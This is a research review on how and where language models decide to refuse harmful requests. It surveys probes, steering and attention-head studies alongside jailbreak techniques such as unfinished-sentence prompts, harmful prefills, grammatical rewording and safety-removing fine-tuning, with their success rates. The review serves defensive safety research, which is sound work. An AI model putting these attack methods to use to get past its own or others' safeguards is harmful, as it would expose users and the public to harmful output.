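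The header also affects the reply after its first word. When Leong and colleagues replaced information at the header tokens while the models wrote the entire reply, the models complied about as often as they did under purpose-built jailbreaks, and sometimes more often. Successful jailbreaks had a similar effect inside Llama-3 8B, keeping the harm reading low at all five header tokens. When an attack failed, the reading began low and rose sharply in the middle layers, particularly at the word "assistant" and the tokens after it.

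In one experiment, they took probes trained on the header and applied them to the first 50 tokens of harmful and harmless replies. In the middle layers of Llama-3 8B, accuracy was fairly high and changed little from one position to the next. Sentences end at different points in different replies, so at any given position most tokens are mid-clause. If the harm signal existed only at full stops, the probes would have done little better than chance at most positions.

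This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that mid-clause tokens carry information about harm. The harmful replies followed harmful requests, so the probe may have detected the request instead of the reply.

Leong and colleagues then steered the model by adding the harm direction to the hidden state at any reply token where the probe's reading passed a threshold. Against an attack in which another model keeps rewording the request, this cut the success rate on Gemma 2 9B from 94.3% to 11.9%. A stronger harm signal can therefore make the model refuse after it has begun to reply, though the success rate does not show whether those refusals started mid-clause or at the next boundary.

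### Harm that stays readable while refusal varies

Two studies from 2026 found that harm could be detected from models' internal activations about equally well across different versions of a request, even though the models refused some versions much less often. Klerings and colleagues rewrote 100 harmful requests and 100 similar-sounding harmless ones in seven grammatical forms, including questions, conditionals and the passive voice. A probe trained only on commands detected harm about as well in the other forms. But when the harmful requests were changed from commands to the form each model handled worst, the share that received a harmful answer in at least one of ten attempts rose by 15 to 71 percentage points, depending on the model.

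The probe was right only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result shows that harm was no harder to detect in the other forms, but it doesn't show that the models reliably recognized harm in any form.

The steering evidence is stronger. Klerings and colleagues took a feature of Gemma 2 2B that responds to commands and amplified it at every token of the prompt. The model then refused every harmful request that it had answered when it was phrased in another grammatical form. Amplifying random features led to refusal in only 18% of cases. Refusal in this model therefore depends on both harm and a signal about grammar, so a probe for harm alone cannot predict it.

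*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) found a similar gap between languages in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. The harm directions for English and five Indian languages were nearly the same in the middle of the network, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90, even though the model refused more reliably in some of these languages than in others. The direction that separated refused from answered requests was almost at right angles to the harm direction in every layer.

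They then tested which of these directions the model uses. The refusal direction tracked refusals best, but steering along it produced at most one refusal in five attempts. Adding the harm direction at every step of generation had far more effect. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size changed about 13% of the harmful cases.

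Adding the harm direction in a single pass raised the probability of a refusal word in the layers just after the intervention, but the effect disappeared before the last layer, so the intervention had to be repeated from token to token. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the model decides at one token, at least for a model that writes out its reasoning first.

### Any-Depth Alignment: putting the header back

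If safety depends on the header, inserting another header partway through a harmful reply might make the model refuse. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Any-Depth Alignment*, starting with probes.

They collected about 22,000 harmless replies from two public datasets and 11,000 harmful ones from a GPT model that they had fine-tuned to comply. Every 25 tokens, up to the 500th, they recorded the hidden state of the last token of the reply so far. At the same points, they also temporarily inserted an assistant header and recorded the hidden state of one of its tokens. They trained a linear classifier on each kind of state to tell harmful replies from harmless ones.

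The probes on the inserted header exceeded 99.5% accuracy on unseen replies across model families including Llama, Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek and gpt-oss. Probes on the last generated token did worse in every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, as the reply grew longer, the two kinds of reply also became easier to separate at the header but harder to separate at the last generated token.

Because all the harmful examples came from one model, the probes might have learned its writing style. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence against this, since the same probes caught harmful replies that other models had written under jailbreak prompts. On Gemma 2 9B, the probes cut the success rate of four attacks from over 50% to 2%, and they flagged almost no harmless answers.

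Among the tokens inserted into Llama-3.1-8B, the word "assistant" gave one of the clearest signals, sometimes clearer than the last token of the full header. The end-of-turn marker also worked well, but a newline carried much less signal than any of the header tokens.

The newline character itself cannot be the reason, because headers also contain newlines. In Gemma 2, Zhang and colleagues tracked several refusal-related features through one harmful reply. The features were almost inactive throughout the harmful text and became strongly active at the inserted header, especially on the word "model" and the newline after it. A newline thus carries a strong refusal signal when it completes a header but little on its own. This is a single example, and they took the features from the base model rather than the chat model, so it illustrates the pattern but does not establish how common it is.

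At regular intervals during a reply, the researchers then copied the conversation, added the header to the copy and let the model generate up to 20 more tokens. If a refusal appeared, they stopped the original reply and returned the refusal. Otherwise they discarded the copy and let the reply continue. They also tried a version that generates no extra tokens and stops the reply whenever the header probe detects harm. The results below are for Gemma 2 9B after a harmful prefill of 500 tokens, on four sets of harmful requests.

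| Requests | Refusal with no intervention | Refusal after a re-inserted header | Stopped by the header probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 90.8% | 100.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 79.2% | 99.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 93.6% | 100.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 responded similarly. It refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill, but re-inserting the header raised the refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 tokens.

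The last column of the table measures detection, since an outside classifier stops the reply whether or not the model would have refused. This distinction matters most for a DeepSeek model trained for reasoning, where re-inserting the header restored refusals much less well but the probe still detected nearly all the harmful replies. Similarly, after Gemma 2 was fine-tuned on harmful examples, the probe still caught about 90% of harmful prefills, so the information remains readable even in models that have largely stopped using it to refuse.

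### What the header says about ordinary boundaries

These results are evidence that refusal does not happen mainly at ordinary boundaries, at least deep into a reply. In the condition with no intervention, Zhang and colleagues checked the next 50 tokens for a refusal. That much text usually contains the end of a sentence, and often more than one, but Gemma 2 9B almost never refused. When a header replaced the ordinary continuation, the model refused in most cases.

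They also placed the header at fixed token counts, which must often have fallen mid-sentence. A model can therefore refuse without finishing the sentence it was writing. This counts against the strictest form of the boundary account, in which the model cannot select refusal until the clause is complete. A defender could reply that the earlier sentences were already complete and harmful, so the model did not need the unfinished one to recognize the harm.

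The experiment does not settle which of the three accounts is right, because a new header puts the model back at the first token of a reply, where all three predict refusal.

The header may not be the only text that works, either. Zhang and colleagues compared re-inserting it with asking the model whether its previous response was harmful. On Gemma 2 9B, asking stopped 95% to 99% of the harmful replies in the table, more than re-inserting the header did. Giving the model another chance to judge the text may matter more than which tokens are used to do it.

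The newline comparison is also limited because Zhang and colleagues inserted newlines at fixed intervals, so many would have interrupted a sentence. The weak signal at these newlines shows that a boundary character alone is not enough to produce a strong one. A newline that the model writes at the natural end of a paragraph could carry a stronger signal. The probes on the last generated token have a related limit, because a single accuracy figure covers full stops, commas and words in mid-clause.

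### What punctuation stores, and the missing comparison

There is good reason to expect signals of harm or refusal at natural boundaries in the text, because Tigges and colleagues showed in their work on sentiment that punctuation can store a summary of the text before it. However, models vary in how much they rely on punctuation this way, and *LLM-Microscope* found as much context in words such as "the".

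Some of the information a model stores there is just that a sentence has ended. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* describes boundary features in the small model SmolLM2, including one labelled as responding to full stops and ellipses and others for dashes and list markers.

A fair test of the boundary account has to remove this general effect of punctuation. Suppose a reply contains a harmful sentence whose harm is plain several words before its end. Let s be the projection onto the refusal direction, and measure it at the full stop and at a word in mid-clause after the harm has become plain. Then do the same in a harmless sentence with the same structure, at the same distance from the start of the reply. The useful quantity is

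D = [s(full stop) − s(word)] in the harmful sentence − [s(full stop) − s(word)] in the harmless sentence

If full stops raise the reading equally in both sentences, D is zero. D should be clearly positive if the boundary account is right, and close to zero if the grammar account is right, because the refusal signal would already be strong in the middle of the clause.

None of the experiments above makes this comparison. Arditi et al. took their directions from the header. Leong et al. followed replies by token position, and Zhang et al. sampled replies every 25 tokens. Chua et al. and Klerings et al. averaged over many tokens when they computed their directions or trained their probes.

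Even a large D would show only that refusal is easier to read at the full stop. Testing whether the model uses the signal there would still require erasing it at single tokens.

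## Behavioural tests with unfinished sentences

A simple way to test the role of boundaries is to remove one and count how often a model still refuses. Kim, Park and Choi, three researchers at the Korean university KAIST, did this in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Language Models* (2025) with 210 harmful questions, 30 in each of seven categories such as fraud, malware and physical harm. In July 2026 they published *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, a longer study with more kinds of unfinished sentence and several checks on the method.

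### Complete and unfinished questions

In the complete form, each question ended with a question mark. For the unfinished form, the researchers replaced the question mark with a comma and added the first few words of an answer. One version introduced an example and the other a method, and both stopped just before giving it. Another model, Gemma 3 12B, judged the replies.

In each cell below, the first figure is the share of replies that were harmful and never refused, and the second is the share that began harmfully and then refused.

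| Model | Complete question | Unfinished, introducing an example | Unfinished, introducing a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 6% + 3% | 39% + 5% | 41% + 26% |
| EXAONE 3.5 2.4B | 8% + 5% | 32% + 15% | 32% + 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7% + 5% | 24% + 8% | 46% + 13% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1% + 2% | 9% + 12% | 12% + 30% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1% + 0% | 3% + 7% | 4% + 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 0% + 0% | 49% + 7% | 70% + 3% |

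All six models wrote harmful text more often when the question was unfinished. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the total rose from 9% to 67% with the words that introduce a method. The base model ended its text at the question mark, so its zero for complete questions does not reflect safety.

The second figures show the delay most clearly. With the method form, Gemma 3 wrote something harmful in 30% of its replies and then refused in nearly nine out of ten of those. Qwen3 went on to refuse in about seven out of ten of its harmful replies, and Llama Instruct in about four out of ten. The base model almost never did, so the late refusals come mainly from the training that turns a base model into a chat model.

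Kim and colleagues explain the cause in two ways that do not quite agree. The first is the grammar account, in which the model has already activated refusal but the unfinished sentence blocks it. The second is closer to the boundary account, in that refusal does not emerge until the harmful content is complete. They also put the probability of refusal at roughly zero while the harmful content is incomplete. That is too strong, because about 45% of replies to unfinished questions were refusals under ordinary instructions, although in some of these the model may have finished the sentence harmlessly before refusing.

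### Where the refusals came

In the longer study, the researchers divided each reply at the token that completed the unfinished sentence. Most of the harmful content came before that token, and most refusals came after it. Refusal distance, the number of tokens before the refusal begins, was greater for unfinished questions than for complete ones.

Counting refusals before and after the first full stop can mislead, because far more of the reply comes after it. Suppose the sentence takes 15 more tokens to finish, the whole reply can run to 200 tokens, and a model that has not yet refused has a 1% chance of refusing at each token. Then 84% of refusals come after the first full stop, even though the full stop has no effect. The KAIST researchers did not calculate the chance of refusal at each token, which is needed to rule this out. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) tracked the probability of refusal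 step by step in a Llama model and found that it rose sharply at certain steps. A more direct test would check whether such steps coincide with the ends of sentences.

The researchers also told models to keep expanding the reply without ending the sentence, and refusal distance grew substantially. In the workshop paper, this kind of instruction raised the share of harmful replies from about 30% to 50% and lowered the share of refusals from 45% to 27%.

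If the distance account were right, making the sentence longer should not have delayed refusal, so the result favours the other two accounts. But an instruction to elaborate endlessly also discourages refusing, since a refusal cuts the answer short. Lindsey and colleagues faced the same problem when they told Claude 3.5 Haiku not to use punctuation. A good control would be to ask for an equally long reply in short sentences. If refusals then came early again, sentence length would explain the delay rather than the demand for more text.

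### Why some unfinished forms were safer

The longer study used nine kinds of added words, which introduced a method, a numbered step, the first item in a sequence, an example, a hypothetical case, a correction, an agreement to help, a tool or an outside source. Words that introduced a method or a numbered step produced the most harm. Words that introduced a hypothetical case or a correction produced less harm than the complete question did.

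None of the nine forms ends where a sentence could end, so if the missing sentence boundary were the whole explanation, all of them should have been more dangerous than the complete question.

Grammar explains part of the difference. After the words that introduce a method, a tool or a source, the sentence still needs a particular kind of phrase, and "I cannot help with that" doesn't fit. A whole new clause can follow the other six, so a refusal is grammatical there. Both of the safer forms are among these six, as expected if grammar matters.

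However, the numbered step also belongs to this group, and it was among the most dangerous forms. So does the first item in a sequence, which raised the rate of harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 25% to 47%, according to human judges. A refusal after these openings would be grammatical but odd, because a reader expects a step or an item, whereas a reader expects a change of course after a correction. The effect seems to depend on whether a refusal would make sense as a continuation, which is a broader condition than syntax. Lindsey and colleagues saw a similar pull from an ingredient list in the Haiku case.

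The researchers suggest a more psychological explanation, that hypothetical wording creates distance from the harmful act and that a correction makes the model reconsider what came before. They did not test either idea, and they also describe hypothetical framing as a known way to get around safeguards. A simpler possibility is that the model often continues a correction by changing the subject, which would reduce harm without any refusal.

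Results from two of OpenAI's closed models are mixed. The judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 1. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the three forms after which a refusal is ungrammatical averaged 0.085, against 0.061 for the other six. For GPT-4o the averages were nearly equal, at 0.031 and 0.033. The numbered step, which was very effective on the open models, had the lowest score on GPT-4o. All these scores are very low, and small differences between them may mean little.

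### Neurons for ending and continuing a sentence

To find out what happens inside the models, the researchers looked for individual neurons in the MLP layers that are active when a sentence is about to end. They gave each token a label y, which was 1 for the token just before a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark and 0 for every other token. For each neuron j, with activation xᵢⱼ at token i, they calculated the correlation

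rⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)² × Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where x̄ⱼ and ȳ are averages over all tokens. They called a neuron a termination neuron if r was at least 0.25. This is a low bar, since a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variance in a neuron's activation. Many of the neurons that pass it probably do other work as well.

They found that these neurons were most common at the token immediately before the punctuation mark, and more common in the later layers than in the early ones. This is where one would expect neurons that help the model write a full stop. The "new sentence" features in Claude differ in that they are active on the full stop itself.

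The search for continuation neurons used two instructions. One told the model to stop as soon as it detected harm, and the other told it to continue without ending. For each instruction I, the researchers collected the set N(I) of neurons whose average activation near the end of a sentence exceeded a threshold. They then took the set difference

N(continue) \ N(stop)

which contains the neurons in the first set that are not in the second. If the first set were {1, 2, 3} and the second {2, 3, 4}, the difference would be {1}. In the last layer of Qwen3 4B, 444 neurons passed the threshold under the instruction to continue and 332 under the instruction to stop, and the difference contained 168.

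The term "continuation neuron" is stronger than this procedure can justify. Every neuron in the set was active near the end of a sentence, but a neuron did not have to make sentences longer to be selected.

The researchers then multiplied the activations of each set by 0.25, 2 or 4 while Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B generated replies. Doubling the activations of the termination neurons produced more immediate refusals and less harm, and reducing them to a quarter had the opposite effect. Amplifying the continuation neurons produced more harm. Amplifying the reverse set, N(stop) \ N(continue), increased refusals only slightly.

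At four times their normal activation, the termination neurons no longer helped, and the models refused less often and wrote unrelated text. This is probably because the intervention acted on every layer and every generated token, so each layer received unusual input from the one below and was then distorted further. Steering neurons with several functions would also have disturbed all of those functions. Strong steering of the continuation neurons also reduced general ability. Qwen3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 42.8% to 35.5% at four times the normal activation, though it hardly changed at the two weaker settings. Gemma's score stayed at about 25%, which is what guessing would give on a test with four options, so the test could not detect a decline.

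Sample outputs in the workshop paper cast more doubt on the labels. As the researchers amplified the continuation set from 0.25 to 4, the completed sentence grew from 25 to 66 characters. When they amplified the reverse set, which should favour stopping, it grew from 25 to 69. These outputs come from only one prompt, but they suggest that the two sets do not control sentence length in opposite directions.

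In a further test, amplifying the continuation neurons also reduced refusals of harmless questions from a set designed to test whether models refuse too readily. The researchers conclude that these neurons suppress refusal broadly. If so, the extra harm does not necessarily come from keeping a sentence open.

Steering the termination neurons gives somewhat better evidence that ending a sentence makes refusal easier, but the result fits both the boundary account and the grammar account. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that none of their interventions made a model break off in the middle of a sentence to refuse.

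### The effect of the chat format

The main experiments in the longer study seem to have used no chat template. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave harmful replies to 32.9% of complete questions in a test without the template, and the same figure appears in the comparison of judges. One printed reply from Qwen3 32B also continues writing as the user instead of answering, which is typical when the template is left out. Without the template, nothing separates the request from the reply, so the model is just continuing a sentence.

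With the template, the unfinished sentence stays in the user's message and the model starts a new reply after the assistant header. The researchers tested two models with and without the template.

| Model | Template | Harmful replies, complete | Harmful replies, unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | No | 32.9% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Yes | 16.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | No | 24.3% | 32.6% |
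| Qwen3 4B | Yes | 42.4% | 65.5% |

In Llama, the template reduced the gap from 25 points to 1.5, which is within sampling error for 210 questions. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that inserting a new header restores refusal. In an ordinary chat service using Llama, an unfinished question may therefore be hardly more dangerous than a complete one.

In Qwen3, by contrast, the gap widened from 8 points to 23, so a header does not cancel the effect of an unfinished sentence in every model. The template also made Qwen3's replies to complete questions more harmful. Without a template, Qwen3 may often have extended the question instead of answering it, but the researchers did not investigate this.

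### What the judge could miss

In the longer study, an attack counted as successful if the judge gave the reply any harmfulness score above 0. The judge's instructions describe scores up to 0.2 as "No harmful content", so some of the successes were harmless by that standard. The researchers repeated the count with stricter thresholds. Above 0.5, the success rates were 13.8% for complete questions and 25.0% for unfinished ones. Above 0.8, they were 9.2% and 17.5%. The difference between the two forms therefore remains under stricter thresholds, but the absolute rates depend heavily on the threshold. The lenient threshold may also explain why Llama's rate for complete questions was 9% in the first study and 33% in the second.

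They also compared judges on one set of replies from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Gemma labelled 32.9% of the replies to complete questions and 63.3% of those to unfinished ones as harmful, while human judges labelled 24.8% and 47.1% as harmful. The researchers argue that any bias in the judge should affect both conditions equally. This held in relative terms, since the unfinished form nearly doubled the rate with either judge, but Gemma's rate exceeded the humans' by 8 percentage points for complete questions and 16 for unfinished ones.

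The measurements of refusal timing are less reliable than those of the amount of harm. The judge model had to give the character position where refusal language first appeared, and a model of this size is unlikely to count characters accurately. It also had to copy roughly the first 30 characters of the refusal, so the positions are reliable only if the researchers used that text to locate the refusal in the reply.

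Nearly all the examples of refusal in the judge's instructions begin a new clause, so the judge, like any search for refusal phrases, is biased towards finding refusals at clause boundaries. It could easily miss a model that changes course within a sentence, as Haiku sometimes did. One steered reply from Qwen3 avoided the harm in the middle of a clause, without any refusal language, by completing a dangerous sentence with a harmless kitchen mixture.

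### Other differences between the two forms

An unfinished question has no sentence boundary at the end, but it also contains extra words that start to answer the request. Those words may weaken refusal for the same reason that a compliant prefill does, whether or not the sentence is complete. The researchers could have tested this by adding a complete sentence that promises a method. If models produced as much harmful content after this sentence as after the unfinished version, the missing boundary would not be the cause.

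The closest thing to a clean comparison was a version of the request that changed only the question mark to a comma. In a repeat of the experiment on 200 unsafe requests from another dataset, the share of harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 59.0% to 75.1%. But the 75.1% figure averages the comma version with the nine kinds of added words, so it doesn't isolate the effect of punctuation.

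The added words also turn a question into the beginning of a statement. Klerings and colleagues showed that grammatical form can weaken refusal even when every sentence is complete. Gemma 2 2B refused all 100 of their harmful requests when they were phrased as commands, but gave harmful answers to 11 when they were phrased as present-tense questions and to 24 when they were phrased as conditionals. They traced this partly to training data. In three public collections used to train chat models, between 59% and 87% of user prompts ended in a command, depending on the collection and the stage of training. Training data with few refusals of questions may contain even fewer refusals of half-finished statements. Unfamiliar wording could therefore have contributed to the KAIST results, along with the missing boundary.

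### Newer models

Newer models did better in both conditions, but much of the improvement came from refusing after they had already written something harmful. Between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, the share of replies to the method form that were harmful and never turned into a refusal fell from 46% to 4%, while the share that were harmful at first and then refused doubled from 13% to 26%. The total share of harmful replies therefore fell from 59% to 30%. Gemma 3 4B is also twice the size of Gemma 2 2B, so its later training may not explain all of the improvement.

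GPT-4o likewise produced fewer severely harmful replies than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers tried to test Claude and other closed models, but those services' safeguards ended many replies early. The newest models with full results, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, date from 2025, and the strongest models of 2026 may behave differently.

### Attention heads that favour continuing or refusing

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology made a tighter comparison. They added the same words, a promise of help followed by the start of a list, to every harmful request. They placed these words either inside the user's message or after the marker that closes it, where the reply begins. Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct usually refused in the first case and complied much more often in the second. Since the words were identical, the difference must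 come from their position.

To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers patched one head at a time between the two versions and measured how much this changed the next-token probabilities. In Llama 2, most heads had little effect, and the important ones were mostly in layers 15–17 and 25–27 of 32.

They then set each important head to zero, calling it a safety head if harmful replies became more frequent and a continuation head if they became less frequent. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Llama 2 complied with the second version 16% of the time. Removing three safety heads raised this to 34%, and removing three continuation heads lowered it to about 11%. Removing three random heads left it almost unchanged. Amplification had larger effects. Multiplying three safety heads by five reduced the rate to about 4%, and doing the same to three continuation heads raised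 it to 64%.

Llama 2's safety heads seem to help represent harm, while Qwen's seem to act on refusal itself. In a test modelled on that of Zhao and colleagues, the researchers asked each model whether requests were harmful, with "Yes" as the answer for harmful ones. Removing Llama 2's safety heads reduced its recognition of harmful requests from 89% to about 52%. Removing Qwen's had no effect on recognition, but amplifying them fivefold cut correct answers from 97% to 45%, apparently because the model's tendency to refuse made it answer "No".

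In the baseline test, Llama 2 gave no actionable help in 84% of cases on AdvBench, even though the added words broke off mid-sentence, at a point where a new clause could follow. In two of three printed examples it immediately began a direct refusal, and in the third it continued the sentence with a warning that the request was unethical. A model can evidently refuse before reaching a sentence boundary when the grammar allows it. However, the researchers limited replies to 32 tokens, so they could not see how many of the remaining 16% would have become refusals after the first sentence.

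## Refusal by distance from the start of the reply: measurements and theory

According to the distance account, a model becomes less likely to refuse as its reply gets longer, regardless of where its sentences end. Most of the support for this comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the term "shallow alignment" and compared chat models with the base models they were built from.

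### How far a chat model departs from its base model

They used two pairs of models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions. For 330 harmful instructions, they obtained harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then gave both models the same answer up to each position k and compared their predictions for the next token, using the KL divergence:

D(k) = Σᵥ p_chat(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) × log [p_chat(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)]

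Here x is the instruction, y is the harmful answer, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. D is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Suppose the only options were refusing and continuing, and the base model gave refusal a probability of 0.01. D would be about 3.8 if the chat model gave refusal a probability of 0.9, and about 0.004 if it gave refusal a probability of 0.02.

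In both pairs, D was much higher at the first few tokens than later. A few tokens into a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions were close to the base model's.

Changing the opening of a reply is enough to make a model look safe. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Llama's base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same words cut the rate for Gemma's base model from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both base models had already learned during pretraining how to continue a refusal.

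*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline in Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 by the twentieth token. The paper also listed the tokens to which the base model gives higher probability than the chat model does. Most were punctuation, line breaks and other formatting, so the KL divergence partly measures changes in style and can be high where the chat model has no tendency to refuse.

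### Refusal after longer prefills

Prefills measure refusal more directly. Qi and colleagues started the Llama chat model's reply with the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue. GPT-4 judged 42.1% of the replies harmful when the prefill was 5 tokens long, 51.5% at 10 tokens, 56.1% at 20 and 57.0% at 40. The first five tokens had a much larger effect than the next 35.

Zhang and colleagues found a steeper fall in refusals. On AdvBench, several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, refused nearly every request without a prefill but fewer than 10% after a harmful prefill of 25 tokens. In the same measurements, Claude Sonnet 4, which they describe as deeply aligned, refused fewer than 25% after 100 tokens, as noted earlier.

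The two studies used different prefills and measured different outcomes. Qi and colleagues counted harmful replies, while Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. A reply that becomes harmless without refusing counts as a success for the model in the first study and a failure in the second.

A 10% chance of refusing within 50 tokens could come from a constant hazard of about 0.2% per token, or from a hazard of 5% at each of two sentence starts and zero everywhere else. Zhang and colleagues recorded whether a refusal appeared but not where, so their measurements fit both patterns equally well.

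There seem to be no published curves of this kind for models released in 2026, and the newest Claude models no longer accept prefills. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) tested recent open-weight models and found all of them vulnerable, most of them almost completely when an attacker could choose among several kinds of prefill. It compared kinds of prefill rather than lengths, so it doesn't show how quickly refusal becomes less likely as the prefill gets longer.

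### Distance or commitment

A harmful prefill moves the model away from the start of its reply, but it also commits the reply to harmful content. Testing whether distance itself matters requires varying it while keeping the length of the harmful text fixed.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, came close to doing this. They placed a harmful passage either at the start of the reply or at a random point in a refusal, in place of the rest of the refusal. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat with some extra training on ordinary refusals, and counted an attack as successful if no refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens.

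| Length of harmful passage | Success at the start of the reply | Success partway through a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| 50 tokens | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 75 tokens | 81.6% | 83.6% |
| 100 tokens | 84.3% | 85.8% |

At each length, the two columns differ by no more than the variation between training runs. The extra distance had no measurable effect on refusal, but a longer harmful passage made refusal less likely. This is evidence against a version of the distance account in which refusal keeps becoming less likely as the reply goes on.

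The comparison does not rule out a distance effect that reaches its full size within the first 25 tokens. The opening refusal could also have made it easier for the model to refuse again, which would hide some effect of distance. Repeating the comparison with harmful passages of one to five tokens would be more informative, because the effect of a prefill at the start still grows rapidly with length in that range.

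*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* provides more evidence that the course of the reply affects whether a model refuses. Its author, Kwon, started Qwen2.5-1.5B's replies to harmful requests with a few harmless words, such as "Here's a fun fact:", and the model then refused at most 7% of the time. The reply was only a few tokens long and contained nothing harmful, but a refusal no longer fit the way it began.

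Kwon also tried to restore refusal in replies that opened with "Sure, here is" by adding the harm direction to hidden states over a window of those words and the next 18 tokens. Adding it over the first half of the window restored refusal in 42% of cases, about as much as adding it throughout. Adding it over the second half restored refusal in only 6%, even at double strength. However, 18 tokens may not be enough for the model to finish its sentence and start a refusal. If sentence boundaries matter, adding the direction in the second half could have made the model ready to refuse in the next sentence, after the window ended.

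The wording of the opening also made a large difference. The same kind of intervention restored refusal in 86% of cases after "Sure," but in only 6–12% after a longer opening that promised a detailed step-by-step guide. The longer opening ended in a colon, where a new clause can begin, so a grammatical opportunity to refuse was not enough to restore refusal reliably.

### Why training changes predictable tokens so little

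Lyu and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to autoregressive consistency, their term for a model's tendency to continue a reply in the direction it has already taken. Their argument starts with how a model learns from a single token.

For each token in its vocabulary, the model computes a score, or logit, z. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

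When a model learns to imitate an example reply, training raises the log probability of the correct token, y. The gradient of log p_y with respect to that token's own logit is

∂ log p_y / ∂z_y = 1 − p_y

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1, the gradient is 0.9, ninety times the 0.01 it would be at a probability of 0.99. A base model is unlikely to open its answer to a harmful request with "I cannot", so training changes that opening a great deal. Once the reply reads "I cannot fulfill your", the model already gives "request" a high probability, so training changes little there.

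To extend this to whole replies, Lyu and colleagues define autoregressive consistency as a property of the base model on a set of texts. For every ε > 0, there must be a position t_c such that

p_base(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁ … yₜ) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c

One theoretical assumption is that the model becomes almost certain of each next token once the reply is long enough, for both the refusals and the harmful replies used in safety training.

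The next step concerns the softmax Jacobian, a matrix A that describes how each probability responds to each logit. Its entries are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere. Its eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of its squared entries, ‖A‖², cannot exceed the sum of its diagonal. Therefore

‖A‖² ≤ 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ² ≤ 1 − p_y² < 1 − (1 − ε)² < 2ε

When the model is nearly certain of the next token, changes to the logits hardly affect the probabilities. For example, ‖A‖ is below 0.15 when ε = 0.01.

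Training changes the model's weights, which change the logits. If C is an upper limit on how strongly the logits respond to the weights, the gradient of the probabilities is smaller than C√(2ε). The gradient of the correct token's log probability is then smaller than C√(2ε) / (1 − ε). The same limit applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), used here to train a model to prefer a refusal over a harmful reply, because its gradient is the difference between the gradients for the two replies, multiplied by a bounded factor.

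So far this covers only the first update. Lyu and colleagues then show that a small update leaves the late tokens almost as predictable as before. If εₖ is the value of ε after k updates,

εₖ₊₁ = εₖ + C√(2εₖ) η‖∇L‖ + (B/2) η²‖∇L‖²

where η is the learning rate, ∇L is the gradient of the training loss and B limits how quickly the gradient of the probabilities can change. Their Theorem 2.1 concludes that, if the updates are small enough, predictions at late positions stay within a chosen tolerance of the base model's.

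### How well the theorem fits real models

The main assumption is far from what Lyu and colleagues measured. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token in the training replies rose steeply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They call this a soft version of the assumption. With ε = 0.5, however, the limit on ‖A‖² is 1, which every probability distribution satisfies. The average gradient on the correct token's logit would be 0.5, more than half of what a token with a probability of 0.1 receives. The theorem therefore can't explain why training would leave late tokens as a whole unchanged.

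The proof's condition on the learning rate is also very strict. Suppose ε starts at 0.01 and the tolerance for late positions is 0.05. If the logits at early positions respond to the weights no more strongly than those at late positions, the condition prevents any early probability from moving by more than about 0.10. Real safety training moves some early probabilities by nearly 1. The proof gives a reason why late tokens change less, but its conditions do not describe the training that makes a model refuse.

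The general mechanism has better support than the theorem. Qi and colleagues did the reverse of safety training by fine-tuning the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples. The gradients were largest at the first few tokens, which the chat model predicted least well. Six updates raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Kwon presents evidence that a compliant opening does not work mainly by suppressing safety training. Kwon tested the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, which had no safety training to suppress. With a compliant opening, the model produced harmful content in 64% of cases. This fell to 25% when Kwon stopped the early part of the reply from attending to the opening. Removing the same amount of attention to other tokens made no difference.

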